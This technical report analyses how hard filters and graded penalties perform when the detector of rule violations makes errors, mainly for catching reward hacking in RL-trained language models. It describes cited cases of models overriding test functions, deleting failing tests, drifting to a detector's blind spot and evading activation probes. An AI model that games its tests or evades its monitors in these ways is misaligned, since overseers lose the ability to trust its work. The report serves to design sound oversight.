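# Hard filters and soft penalties when the violation detector makes mistakes

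## The two designs and the errors a detector can make

Developers often optimise an AI system for a score while forbidding some of the ways to earn it. A coding model should pass its tests without tampering with them, and a medical chatbot should satisfy patients without endorsing a wrong diagnosis. Nobody can read every output, so a classifier has to decide which ones break the rule, and classifiers make mistakes. The developer must also decide what to do with the outputs it flags. A hard filter discards them, while a soft penalty keeps them but lowers their scores.

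*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a clear example of the errors a detector can make. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and told it that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer. If the model's own code defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one. Some of the replacements they observed contained only a bare return statement, and others printed the test values without checking them. A program that passes earns 3.0 points, plus 0.5 for compiling, whether it passes honestly or by tampering. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. To catch it, the team had other language models read the answers. The best of the four they benchmarked, Kimi K2.5, flagged 87% of the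 tampered answers and 4.7% of the others. The 13% of tampered answers it missed would have kept their 3.5 points.

### Violations, detectors and thresholds

The reward is the number the optimiser is designed to increase. A violation is an output or action that breaks the rule, whether or not anything detects it; every other output is compliant. A detector is a classifier that scores each output, here between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. Its detection rate, t, is the share of violations it flags, and its miss rate is 1 − t. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of compliant outputs it flags. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them violations, and the detector has t = 0.8 and f = 0.1.

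| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliant outputs | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The detector misses 20 violations, which keep their full reward. It is right about 890 of the 1,000 outputs, yet more than half of its flags fall on compliant ones, because compliant outputs are nine times as common as violations. Neither t nor f depends on how common violations are, so the same detector's flags can be mostly right for one model and mostly wrong for a model that produces fewer violations.

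Much of the relevant research uses the opposite vocabulary. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, which are programs or models that check whether an answer is correct. In that survey, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which this report calls a missed violation, and a "false negative" is what this report calls a false alarm. Youden's index, t − f, is the same in both vocabularies and equals 0.7 in the table above. When it is zero, the detector flags violations and compliant outputs at the same rate, so its flags carry no information.

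The rates also depend on whether the developer counts every attempt to cheat as a violation or only those that succeed, and a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing its code. If another test still fails, the exploit has not worked, but the agent has still cheated. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the paper compares two ways of training a detector. Detectors trained only on successful exploits ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one on the same problem in 13% to 65% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Detectors trained on attempts did so in 96% or more.

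The simplest kind of detector is a program. In the test environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after finds it. Few rules can be checked this easily. Another kind of detector is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the output and rates it according to written instructions. Wong and colleagues asked their judge for a whole number from 0 to 10. Their instructions described reward hacking in general terms without revealing the loophole, and warned the judge not to take the answer's own comments at face value.

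An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a language model's output from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model writes. Probes add little computation because the model has already done most of what they need. The most accurate monitor that Jiang and colleagues built, which combines probes with simple features of the finished code, adds about 8 milliseconds. Finding suitable training examples is harder. Wong and colleagues trained their main coding probe on examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance from other datasets, then used it to detect test tampering.

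Moving the threshold on any of these scored detectors reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Wong and colleagues report results for three settings of that coding probe on answers from the coding environment. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to the 100 violations and 900 compliant outputs from the earlier example.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms |
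|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 13 | 7 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 51 | 86 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 88 | 357 |

The team had chosen these thresholds to give false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's validation data. On real coding answers, the lowest threshold produced almost four times as many false alarms as planned, so a rate measured on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Judges return whole numbers, which allow only a few thresholds. For one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, none of them met the 5% target, and the strictest usable one gave a false-alarm rate of 11%.

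### Four ways to use the score

Here r(x) is the reward of an output x, s(x) is its detector score, and τ is the threshold. The table defines four designs and applies each to two tampered programs worth 3.5 points each, with detector scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The examples use τ = 0.48, a maximum penalty of 3 points, and, for the soft filter, a probability of 1 − s(x) of keeping the output.

| Design | Formula | Tampered, score 0.6 | Tampered, score 0.3 |
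|---|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | keep x only if s(x) < τ | removed | keeps 3.5 |
| Flat penalty | r(x) − p if s(x) ≥ τ, otherwise r(x) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Graded penalty | r(x) − λ·s(x) | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Soft filter | keep x with probability k(s(x)), where k falls as s rises | 40% chance of keeping 3.5 | 70% chance of keeping 3.5 |

The hard filter and the flat penalty use only the flag, so neither affects the second program. The graded penalty and the soft filter use the score itself, so they also affect programs below the threshold, including honest ones. A correct solution with a score of 0.3 would be treated exactly like the tampered one in every row, because all four designs act on the score alone. Some versions of the soft filter give each output a weight instead of a probability. How large p must be to deter a violation depends on t, f and what the violation earns.

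Papers use different names for these designs. Wong and colleagues call a flat penalty "thresholded" and a graded one "progressive". They stretch judges' scores so that an output exactly at the threshold receives half the maximum penalty, because useful thresholds for judges often lie far below the middle of the scale. *Countdown-Code* uses a flat penalty, while Jiang and colleagues use their monitor's score to penalise shortcuts.

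### What follows a rejection

A penalty lowers an output's reward but leaves the output where it was. "Discard" is less definite because it doesn't specify what the system does next, and the consequences differ a good deal depending on that choice.

The system may give no answer when the detector flags a violation. In the running example, 170 of 1,000 requests then go unanswered, 90 of them because of false alarms, and 20 violations still get through.

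It may instead draw again until some output passes. Every request now gets an answer, at an average cost of about 1.2 draws, and the violations that reach users rise slightly, from 20 to 24 per 1,000. The reason is that each delivered answer comes from the unflagged column of the first table, where 20 of 830 outputs are violations. If v is the share of violations among the model's raw outputs, their share among delivered answers is

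v(1 − t) / [v(1 − t) + (1 − v)(1 − f)].

The number of draws does not appear in this formula, so drawing more cannot help. Task difficulty does matter, because it affects v. With the same detector, a model that violates on half of its draws delivers a violation 18% of the time, and one that violates on 90% of its draws delivers one 67% of the time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work that found a similar limit on code benchmarks, where wrong programs that pass the tests limit how much resampling can help, however much computing power is used.

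During training, no user is waiting for an answer, so the system can discard a flagged sample instead of learning from it. This is called screening. Most of the experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper and 16 in the coding experiments of Wong and colleagues. Each answer receives a reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

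If one tampered program in a group of four earns 3.5 and three honest failures earn 0.5 each for compiling, the average reward is 1.25. The tampered program then has an advantage of +2.25, and each failure has −0.75. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that some variants drop this step because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. It also notes that every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the line that disables the tests and the harmless lines around it equally.

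Wong and colleagues implement screening by removing a flagged answer from both the group's average and the update, so the reward pushes the model neither towards nor away from that answer. A penalised answer stays in the group and counts towards the average.

Most such training also uses KL regularisation, which penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The KL penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The same textbook shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). Suppose a violation starts as one output in a thousand and scores 3 points more than everything else. At β = 1 its odds grow about twentyfold, and it ends up at roughly 2% of outputs.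 At β = 0.3 its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and it ends up at roughly 96%. A small β therefore lets even a rare missed violation become the norm, provided that the model can find it and the detector keeps missing it.

### Random errors and blind spots

Whether it keeps escaping depends on the kind of mistake the detector makes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors by what they depend on. An error is random if, given the truth about the output, it does not depend on the prompt or the output. Its rate then stays constant however the model changes, and no strategy can target it. Wong and colleagues create errors of this kind by randomly flipping some of the true labels, and they call the result an unhackable monitor. Real detectors' errors tend to be systematic, meaning that they depend on features of the output, so t and f can change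 as the model learns to produce or avoid those features.

A blind spot is a type of violation that the detector consistently misses and that an optimiser can learn to produce. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example. A model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns 1.0 for the right answer. By mistake, the reward adds 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The detector flags all of these words except "indeed". "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" both earn 1.1, but only the first is flagged. If the model uses one of the four words in each answer, and uses them equally often, the detection rate is 75%. If it switches to "indeed" alone, the rate falls to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed.

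False alarms can also be systematic. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a string-matching checker set to match "1/2" may reject "0.5". A model can often learn to avoid such errors by changing its answer format, which is harmless in itself.

Evasion is any change in the model's behaviour or internal activity that lowers detection without ending the violation. Wong and colleagues distinguish two forms of evasion against probes. In semantic evasion, the model moves towards outputs that the probe already misjudged before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations shift so that the probe misses violations it would once have caught. Only semantic evasion requires a weakness that testing the probe before training could in principle have found.

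A detector's exploitability is how common missed violations become after optimisation, compared with how common they were before. In the running example, missed violations start at 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Suppose training drives the model to violate on every output. If the detector's errors are random, it still flags 80% of what the model writes, so missed violations can reach at most 20% of the model's samples, ten times the starting share. A system that searches through many samples can still select those whose violations the detector misses. If the 20 misses all belong to one kind of violation, the model can write only that kind, and missed violations reach 100%, fifty times the starting share. The model must first come across this blind spot, so Gupta and Joshi count a systematic miss as exploitable only when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

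## One choice with a noisy verdict: what each design lets through

An optimiser has two options, one that complies with the rule and is worth 1.0, and one that violates it and is worth 1.5. The detector has the same rates as before, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and its errors are random, so its verdicts on the two options are independent. The figures for this example are calculated from those four numbers, not measured.

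What each design lets through depends a good deal on whether the optimiser sees the verdicts before it chooses. A program that picks the best of several finished answers sees them first, but a trained policy doesn't, because training has already fixed how often it produces violations by the time the detector reads any particular output.

### Choosing after the verdicts

| What the detector flags | Probability | Hard filter | Penalty above 0.5 | Penalty below 0.5 |
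|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the violating option | 72% | compliant | compliant | violation |
| Both options | 8% | no choice | violation | violation |
| Neither option | 18% | violation | violation | violation |
| Only the compliant option | 2% | violation | violation | violation |
| **Total violations** | | **20%** | **28%** | **100%** |

The filter and the larger penalty differ only in the 8% of cases where the detector flags both options. In those cases, the filter leaves nothing to choose. The penalty takes the same amount off the violation's 1.5 and the compliant option's 1.0, so the violation still leads by 0.5, whether the penalty is 0.6 or 600. A penalty below 0.5 never changes the choice, because a flagged violation still beats an unflagged compliant option.

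If the detector catches a share t of violations and wrongly flags a share f of compliant options, the filter lets through a share 1 − t of violations and a sufficiently large penalty lets through 1 − t + tf. The gap, tf, grows as the detector catches more violations. If the detector caught every violation but wrongly flagged 10% of compliant options, the filter would let no violations through and the penalty would let through 10%.

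The filter's 8-point lead means little on its own because it depends on what other options are available. If the optimiser can also do nothing, for a reward of 0, any penalty above 1.5 makes doing nothing better than either flagged option, and the penalty reproduces the filter's results exactly. If the third option is instead a second compliant one worth 1.0, the detector flags everything only 0.8% of the time, so the penalty's violation rate falls to 20.8%. The filter also loses its lead if the system has to return something and its developer lets it take the highest reward whenever the filter has removed everything. The system then violates 28% of the time.

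Neither design prevents the other 20% of violations, which the detector misses. The violating option then keeps its full 1.5 and wins. A search through many candidates finds such misses more often.

### Committing before the verdict

Now suppose the optimiser has to settle on one option before the detector reads it, so that only the average reward of each option counts. Under a flat penalty p, violating earns 1.5 − 0.8p on average and complying earns 1.0 − 0.1p. Complying is better once 0.7p exceeds 0.5, which means a penalty above 0.71. The general rule is

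deterring penalty = (reward advantage of violating) / (t − f).

The denominator is Youden's index. It appears because a compliant policy also sometimes incurs the penalty, so only the difference between the expected penalties for violating and complying deters violations.

Economists who study crime have used this result for decades. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit it to a 1986 paper by Png and state that the sanction divided by the gain from the crime must exceed 1 / (1 − the sum of the two error probabilities). With a miss rate of 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the sanction must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the gain. An extra percentage point of wrongful convictions therefore weakens deterrence as much as an extra point of wrongful acquittals. The reason, according to Polinsky and Shavell (2008) in *law, public enforcement of*, is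 that a wrongful acquittal lowers the expected fine for breaking the law, while a wrongful conviction raises the expected fine for obeying it.

The equality holds for people who care only about the average outcome. In a laboratory experiment by Rizzolli and Stanca, participants decided whether to steal from one another under various error probabilities. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and wrongful convictions weakened it more, but the difference disappeared when the expected utility gain from stealing was the same across conditions. An optimiser that maximises average reward fits the simple formula better than most people do.

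In the formula, the policy switches abruptly from always violating at a penalty of 0.70 to never violating at 0.72. Trained models seem to respond more gradually. *Countdown-Code* used an exact tamper detector and reports that raising the flat penalty reduced reward hacking on two coding benchmarks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, the rate fell from 38% to 15%, and on LeetCodeDataset it fell from 14% to 3%.

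### How much a rejection can take away

A filter can also deter, provided that rejection costs the policy something. Suppose a rejected output earns nothing. Violating then earns 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 on average, and complying earns 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90. Violating becomes attractive only if

(reward of violating) / (reward of complying) > (1 − f) / (1 − t),

which is 4.5 here. A violation worth 1.5 is nowhere near that limit.

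The table keeps f at 0.1 and lowers the detection rate. The two middle columns give average rewards under the filter.

| Detection rate | Deterring penalty | Violating, filter | Complying, filter | Highest reward ratio the filter deters | Does the filter deter a violation worth 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 4.5 | yes |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.25 | yes |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 1.29 | no |

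The filter stops deterring violations when t falls below 0.4. The penalty still deters them at t = 0.3, and would at t = 0.2 if the developer raised it to 5. A large enough penalty fails only when t falls to f, where the formula divides by zero.

The designs differ because a filter can take away only the reward that was on offer. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the same limit in accident law. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since they cannot pay more than they have. A policy under a filter faces this limit on every output, whereas a penalty can exceed the reward and make the total negative.

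Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, build both kinds of loss into one model, in which a firm such as a lender accepts or rejects applicants who may fake their data. An applicant who is caught forfeits acceptance and may also pay a penalty. In their worked example, acceptance is worth 1, earning a genuine credential costs 0.6, and faking a report of assets costs 0.2. With a penalty of 1, getting caught costs 2, including the lost acceptance. At a detection probability of 5%, faking has a total expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, the total is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. With the penalty, a detection probability of 20% is enough to deter faking, compared with 40% if the firm could only reject the applicant.

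A developer can combine the filter and the penalty by rejecting flagged outputs and also penalizing them. At t = 0.3 in the two-option example, a penalty of just over 0.75 on top of rejection deters the violation, while a penalty alone has to exceed 2.5.

The filter has an advantage here because nobody has to tune it. A developer who believes that violations are worth 1.5 and sets the penalty at 0.75 leaves almost no margin. If some violation turns out to be worth 1.6, the policy will choose it every time. The filter automatically removes more reward when it rejects a higher-reward violation. But its strength depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 point to every reward makes the options worth 2.5 and 2.0, and the filter then deters violations even at t = 0.3, because a rejection removes more reward. The penalty needed to deter violations doesn't change, since it depends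 only on the difference between the options.

The designs also differ when they fail to deter violations. At t = 0.3, the policy violates every time under either the filter or a penalty of 2.0. The filter still blocks 30% of its outputs, while the penalty blocks none.

If violating and complying earned the same reward, the filter's condition would reduce to t > f. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same boundary for reinforcement learning with a verifier that gives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, with random errors. Wrong answers disappear when Youden's index is positive and come to dominate when it is negative. GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, with artificial noise in the rewards, reproduced the switch at zero. Above zero, noise mainly slowed learning. Wrong answers have no reward advantage in that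 work, whereas the tampered programs in earlier examples have one over honest failures, which is why a filter may need a detector considerably better than chance.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) offers some support, beyond this arithmetic, for a penalty's slow decline. It designs penalties for language-model agents that trade in a marketplace, using customers' complaints as the detector. The penalty applies only above a complaint rate slightly higher than an honest merchant would get by chance, so the worst case is a liar who fabricates as much as possible while staying within that limit. The amount such a liar can fabricate without penalty also has t − f in its denominator. When detection fell to 0.3, residual harm rose from 0.023 to 0.088 on the paper's scale, and the scheme collapsed only when complaints about liars became almost as rare as mistaken complaints.

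### A filter that redraws

The filter no longer deters violations if the system tries again after each rejection. A policy that always violates will eventually get an output past the detector, after five draws on average, and receive a reward of 1.5, compared with 1.0 for a compliant policy. Violating therefore gets a higher reward at any detection rate below 100%.

Violating can become the better choice even when retries are limited. With up to four draws, violating earns 0.89 on average and complying earns almost exactly 1.0, but with up to five, violating earns 1.01. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computing power between generating answers and checking them, splits the success of a system that returns a random accepted answer into the chance that the verifier accepts anything and the precision of what it accepts. More draws raise only the first, and a low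 chance of acceptance was the only thing that made violating unattractive.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for each draw would restore some deterrence, because the violating policy needs 5 draws on average and the compliant one needs 1.1. This deduction is itself a penalty, and it would have to exceed about 0.13 per draw to deter violations in this example. A filter that scores a rejection as zero deters violations up to a limit, but one that replaces the rejected output or leaves it out of the calculation may not deter them at all.

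### Why the penalty needs random errors

The deterring-penalty formula multiplies the penalty by t, which assumes that every violation the policy could choose is equally likely to be flagged. This assumption can hold even if the detector is a fixed classifier that gives the same output the same score each time, as long as nothing the policy can control predicts which violations the classifier will miss.

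Suppose instead that the detector always misses one kind of violation, which makes up a fifth of the total, and catches all the others. A policy that learns to produce only that kind earns 1.5 whatever the penalty. Complying earns 1.0 − 0.1p, so raising the penalty from 0.71 to 2.5 lowers the reward for complying from 0.93 to 0.75 and makes the violation relatively more attractive. The filter also fails, since complying earns 0.9 and the violation still earns 1.5, but it has no penalty that someone could raise and so widen the gap.

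A large penalty can still help when the detector catches some kinds of violation poorly but misses none entirely. A penalty of p deters every kind of violation whose detection rate exceeds f + 0.5/p. At p = 3 that threshold is 27%, while the filter needs a detection rate above 40%. A developer who suspects that the detector has such weaknesses therefore has a reason to prefer the penalty and to set it well above the level that the average detection rate suggests.

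Training experiments suggest that a verifier's average error rate can be a very poor guide to the harm its errors cause. Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result, whereas a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" drove true performance to nearly zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports a milder case. Its imperfect test suites did not make wrong programs more common on average, but the reward they wrongly gave was concentrated on tasks that a static analysis could predict.

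### What false alarms cost

Besides affecting deterrence, false alarms directly affect good outputs. In the example, the filter blocks 10 of every 100 outputs from a fully compliant policy. Under the penalty, the detector flags the same 10, but the system still delivers them, and only their scores are reduced.

When the optimiser has access to the verdicts, the penalty can also change its choice. Suppose it has two compliant answers, worth 1.0 and 0.2, and the detector wrongly flags the better one. A filter removes the better answer and leaves the poorer one. A penalty of 0.71 reduces the better answer to 0.29, which still wins. If the poorer answer were worth 0.6, it would win under either design. A wrongly flagged option still wins only when its lead over the next one is larger than the penalty, so a very large penalty discards good options much as a filter does.

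Raising the penalty when detection is poor works only up to a limit. Suppose the policy can refuse the task and earn 0. Complying earns 1.0 − 0.1p, so above a penalty of 10 the policy earns more by refusing everything. The penalty must therefore be between 0.71 and 10 at t = 0.8, and between 2.5 and 10 at t = 0.3. At t = 0.15 the two limits meet and no penalty produces compliant work, even though t still exceeds f.

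In general, a suitable penalty exists only when the reward ratio is below t/f. The filter's limit is (1 − f)/(1 − t). With f = 0.1 and t = 0.8, the limits are 8 for the penalty and 4.5 for the filter. Raising t to 0.95 changes them to 9.5 and 18. The penalty can handle more tempting violations than the filter if the detector's miss rate, 1 − t, is higher than its false-accusation rate, f, and only less tempting ones if it is lower.

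Economists reach a similar conclusion about excessive enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in desirable activities. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, once audits can accuse honest applicants, welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter faking. They also find that a firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers the reverse. An AI developer who uses an enormous penalty to make up for a weak detector is making the same choice as the firm.

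When Jiang and colleagues penalised a coding model in proportion to a self-report score, the penalty also fell on honest code, and honest solutions that passed made up only 6.2% of attempts in training up to step 360. Penalising only the part of the score above 0.5, which spares honest code with a low score, raised that share to 17.1%. It also raised cheating late in training to 5.2% of passing solutions.

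False alarms do more damage if they stop a task halfway. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) trains policies to avoid interventions, each of which carries a reward of −1. Missed interventions shrink the average penalty in proportion to the miss rate, but a false alarm ends the episode, so the policy never sees the states that would have followed. A 1% chance of a false alarm at each step stops about 40% of compliant 50-step episodes. Even so, the method held up well against misses and was somewhat sensitive to false alarms only at extremely high rates.

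### A planner that stalled

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) shows how a noisy constraint signal can leave a filter with very little to work with. Its planner, TierCEM, uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many random plans, keeps the best few and samples again around those. Each round draws 1,200 plans of eight moves and keeps 24. After ten rounds the planner carries out four moves and starts again.

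In the relevant test, the planner had to steer a point to a goal while keeping it outside a forbidden disk and inside a square workspace. The planner computed each plan's distance to each boundary, with positive values for safe plans. It filtered out plans with a distance of zero or less, but if a constraint eliminated every plan, it kept those with the smallest violations. The researchers then degraded the information in several ways, with five random seeds for each. The point counts as having arrived when it is within 0.5 of the goal, and a negative clearance means that it entered the disk.

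| Information available to the planner | Closest distance to goal | Smallest clearance from the disk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints applied | 0.21 | −0.85 | arrives through the disk |
| Exact distances | 0.23 | +0.67 | arrives safely |
| Distances predicted by a small neural network | 0.23 | +0.68 | arrives safely |
| The same network, trained on only half the workspace | 3.31 | +0.61 | never arrives |
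| Exact distances plus Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.35) | 3.94 | +1.00 | never arrives |
| Exact distances, but an 80% error in predicted speed | 0.23 | −0.27 | arrives, with violations in 3 of 5 seeds |

With noise, the planner kept farther from the disk than it did with exact distances, and stopped almost 4 units short of the goal. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues describe it as stalling before "phantom unsafe regions". Random noise errs in both directions, but it probably made the planner more cautious because one moment that looks unsafe is enough to rule out a whole plan. If a detector raised independent false alarms on 10% of safe moments, it would reject 57% of safe eight-move plans. The planner could always stand still without breaking a rule.

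The violations came from the planner with the wrong speed. It measured distances exactly, but for positions the point would not occupy, so unsafe plans passed the filter. The effect was the same as missing a violation, even though the constraint signal contained no error.

This is good evidence that false alarms can paralyse a filter, but it doesn't show that a penalty would have done better, because the researchers did not run a penalty-based planner with the same noise. They compared the two designs on another task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target while avoiding an obstacle and keeping to a lane. The filter is an older method, constrained cross-entropy, which searches for plans that satisfy the constraints before it optimises for the task. The penalty planner adds the constraints to the task score with a weight of 0.5. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

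| Design and information | Final error (pixels) | Time in violation, obstacle | Time in violation, lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, exact | 21 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Penalty, exact | 17 | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Filter, learned | 105 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Penalty, learned | 22 | 34.8% | 19.9% |

With worse information, the filter performed worse at the task and the penalty complied less with the constraint. The comparison isn't a clean test of detector errors, since the planners with learned constraint signals also relied on a learned model of how the block moves. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the two-option example when the system can always do nothing. *StochSIPP* (2026) reports a similar split among route planners facing uncertain obstacles. Risk-taking planners failed in about half of the trials on fifty test maps, and conservative ones returned no plan when every route contained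 an uncertain gate.

A heavy enough penalty can stall a planner too. In another navigation test by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, with exact distances, the point could reach its goal only by crossing a forbidden disk or leaving its lane. Constrained cross-entropy never reached the goal and never broke a constraint. With penalty weights from 0.05 to 2, the point reached the goal in all 20 runs and crossed the disk every time. At a weight of 5, it reached the goal in only 2 runs.

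## Choosing the best of many candidates: why missed violations rise to the top

When a system draws many candidates and returns one, a single violation that the detector missed can be enough to produce a bad output. How often this happens depends on how the system chooses among the candidates that pass the detector. As the number of candidates grows, the share of outputs that are violations levels off if the system picks at random, but may keep rising if it picks the candidate with the highest reward.

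### Picking at random from what passes

Suppose the system draws N candidates, discards the flagged ones and returns one of the rest at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives the probability that it returns a compliant output:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the probability that a candidate is both compliant and unflagged, and s is the probability that it is unflagged. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one candidate is unflagged, and a/s is the probability that an unflagged candidate is compliant.

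If half the candidates are compliant, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and s = 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

| Candidates drawn | Compliant output | Violation | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| 8 | 82% | 18% | 0.2% |

As with redrawing, the compliant share cannot exceed a/s (about 82%), called the precision ceiling. Extra draws replace empty results with 4.5 compliant outputs for every violation.

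In verifier papers, a false positive is a missed violation, so the true positive rate is 1 − f and the false positive rate is 1 − t. Mistakenly using t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 as the verifier's true and false positive rates gives a ceiling of 89%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the ordinary unit tests of two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the detector, and much longer test suites to check which programs were actually correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their programs that passed the unit tests were wrong.

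Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs make up a larger share of the passing ones when the model is weak. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured a different quantity, the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the detector's miss rate. It found that this rate rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. The two findings can both be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but the tests catch a smaller proportion of them. A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to measure t again.

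### Paying for a stricter detector

Drawing more candidates makes a stricter threshold practical, which can raise the ceiling. The table applies the formula to the three settings of the coding probe that Wong and colleagues tested, assuming again that half the candidates comply, and also that the system redraws until one passes.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision ceiling | Average draws per output |
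|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 53% | 1.1 |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 65% | 1.4 |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 83% | 2.8 |

The strictest setting wrongly rejects two in five compliant outputs, but it has by far the highest ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − f)/(1 − t) and false alarms only require extra draws. When no extra draws are available, false alarms do much more harm. In one test on software issues, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. The paper's planner used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

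Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy filtering can achieve depends only on how often the model is right to begin with and on the detector's ROC curve. For every threshold, this curve plots the share of compliant outputs that pass against the share of violations that pass. As the threshold tightens until almost nothing passes, accuracy approaches a limit set by the slope of the curve at that end. Accuracy at lenient thresholds depends on the opposite end. Two detectors can therefore perform identically over the first few draws and very differently over many, which Dorner and colleagues also observed with Qwen and Llama models on school mathematics problems. A trial with a lenient filter and few draws is therefore poor evidence of how a strict filter will perform with many.

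Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the loss in terms of Youden's index, J = t − f. If c is the compliant share of the raw candidates, a system that redraws until something passes falls short of perfect selection by

(1 − c)(1 − cJ/s).

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7/0.55), or 18%, the same figure as before. Their more general analysis limits how far the selected outputs can depart from what the model normally produces. As that limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, because an ideal selector gains more than one with a fallible detector. The shortfall may then shrink if the detector is good enough, and finally it levels off.

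### Picking the highest reward

Most systems that draw many candidates do so to find an especially good one. Suppose such a system returns the unflagged candidate with the highest reward. The outcome then depends on how many of the candidates at the very top of the reward range are compliant, rather than on the average precision a/s.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N sampling as a contest between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. When candidates must follow rules, the contest is between the best compliant candidate and the best violation. As N grows, the group with the heavier upper tail of reward wins, whatever its average. For Gaussian rewards, that is the group with the larger standard deviation, and the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal.

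The awkward case is the one in which compliant outputs have the higher mean and violations the wider spread. Extra candidates then help at first and later do harm. The best of n Gaussian draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the two groups' best candidates draw level when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_v + σ_v√(2 ln n),

where c stands for compliant outputs and v for violations. Solving for n gives the crossover:

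n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_v)² / (2(σ_v − σ_c)²)].

If rewards for compliant candidates have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and rewards for violations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, the crossover comes at about 260 candidates. It is very sensitive to the standard deviation of the violations' rewards, falling to 7 candidates at 1.5 and rising to about 270,000 at 1.2.

The next table shows the share of returned outputs that comply in the 1.3 case, where half the raw candidates are compliant. I calculated the shares numerically, with and without a hard filter that has t = 0.8, f = 0.1 and random errors.

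| Candidates drawn | No filter | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% |
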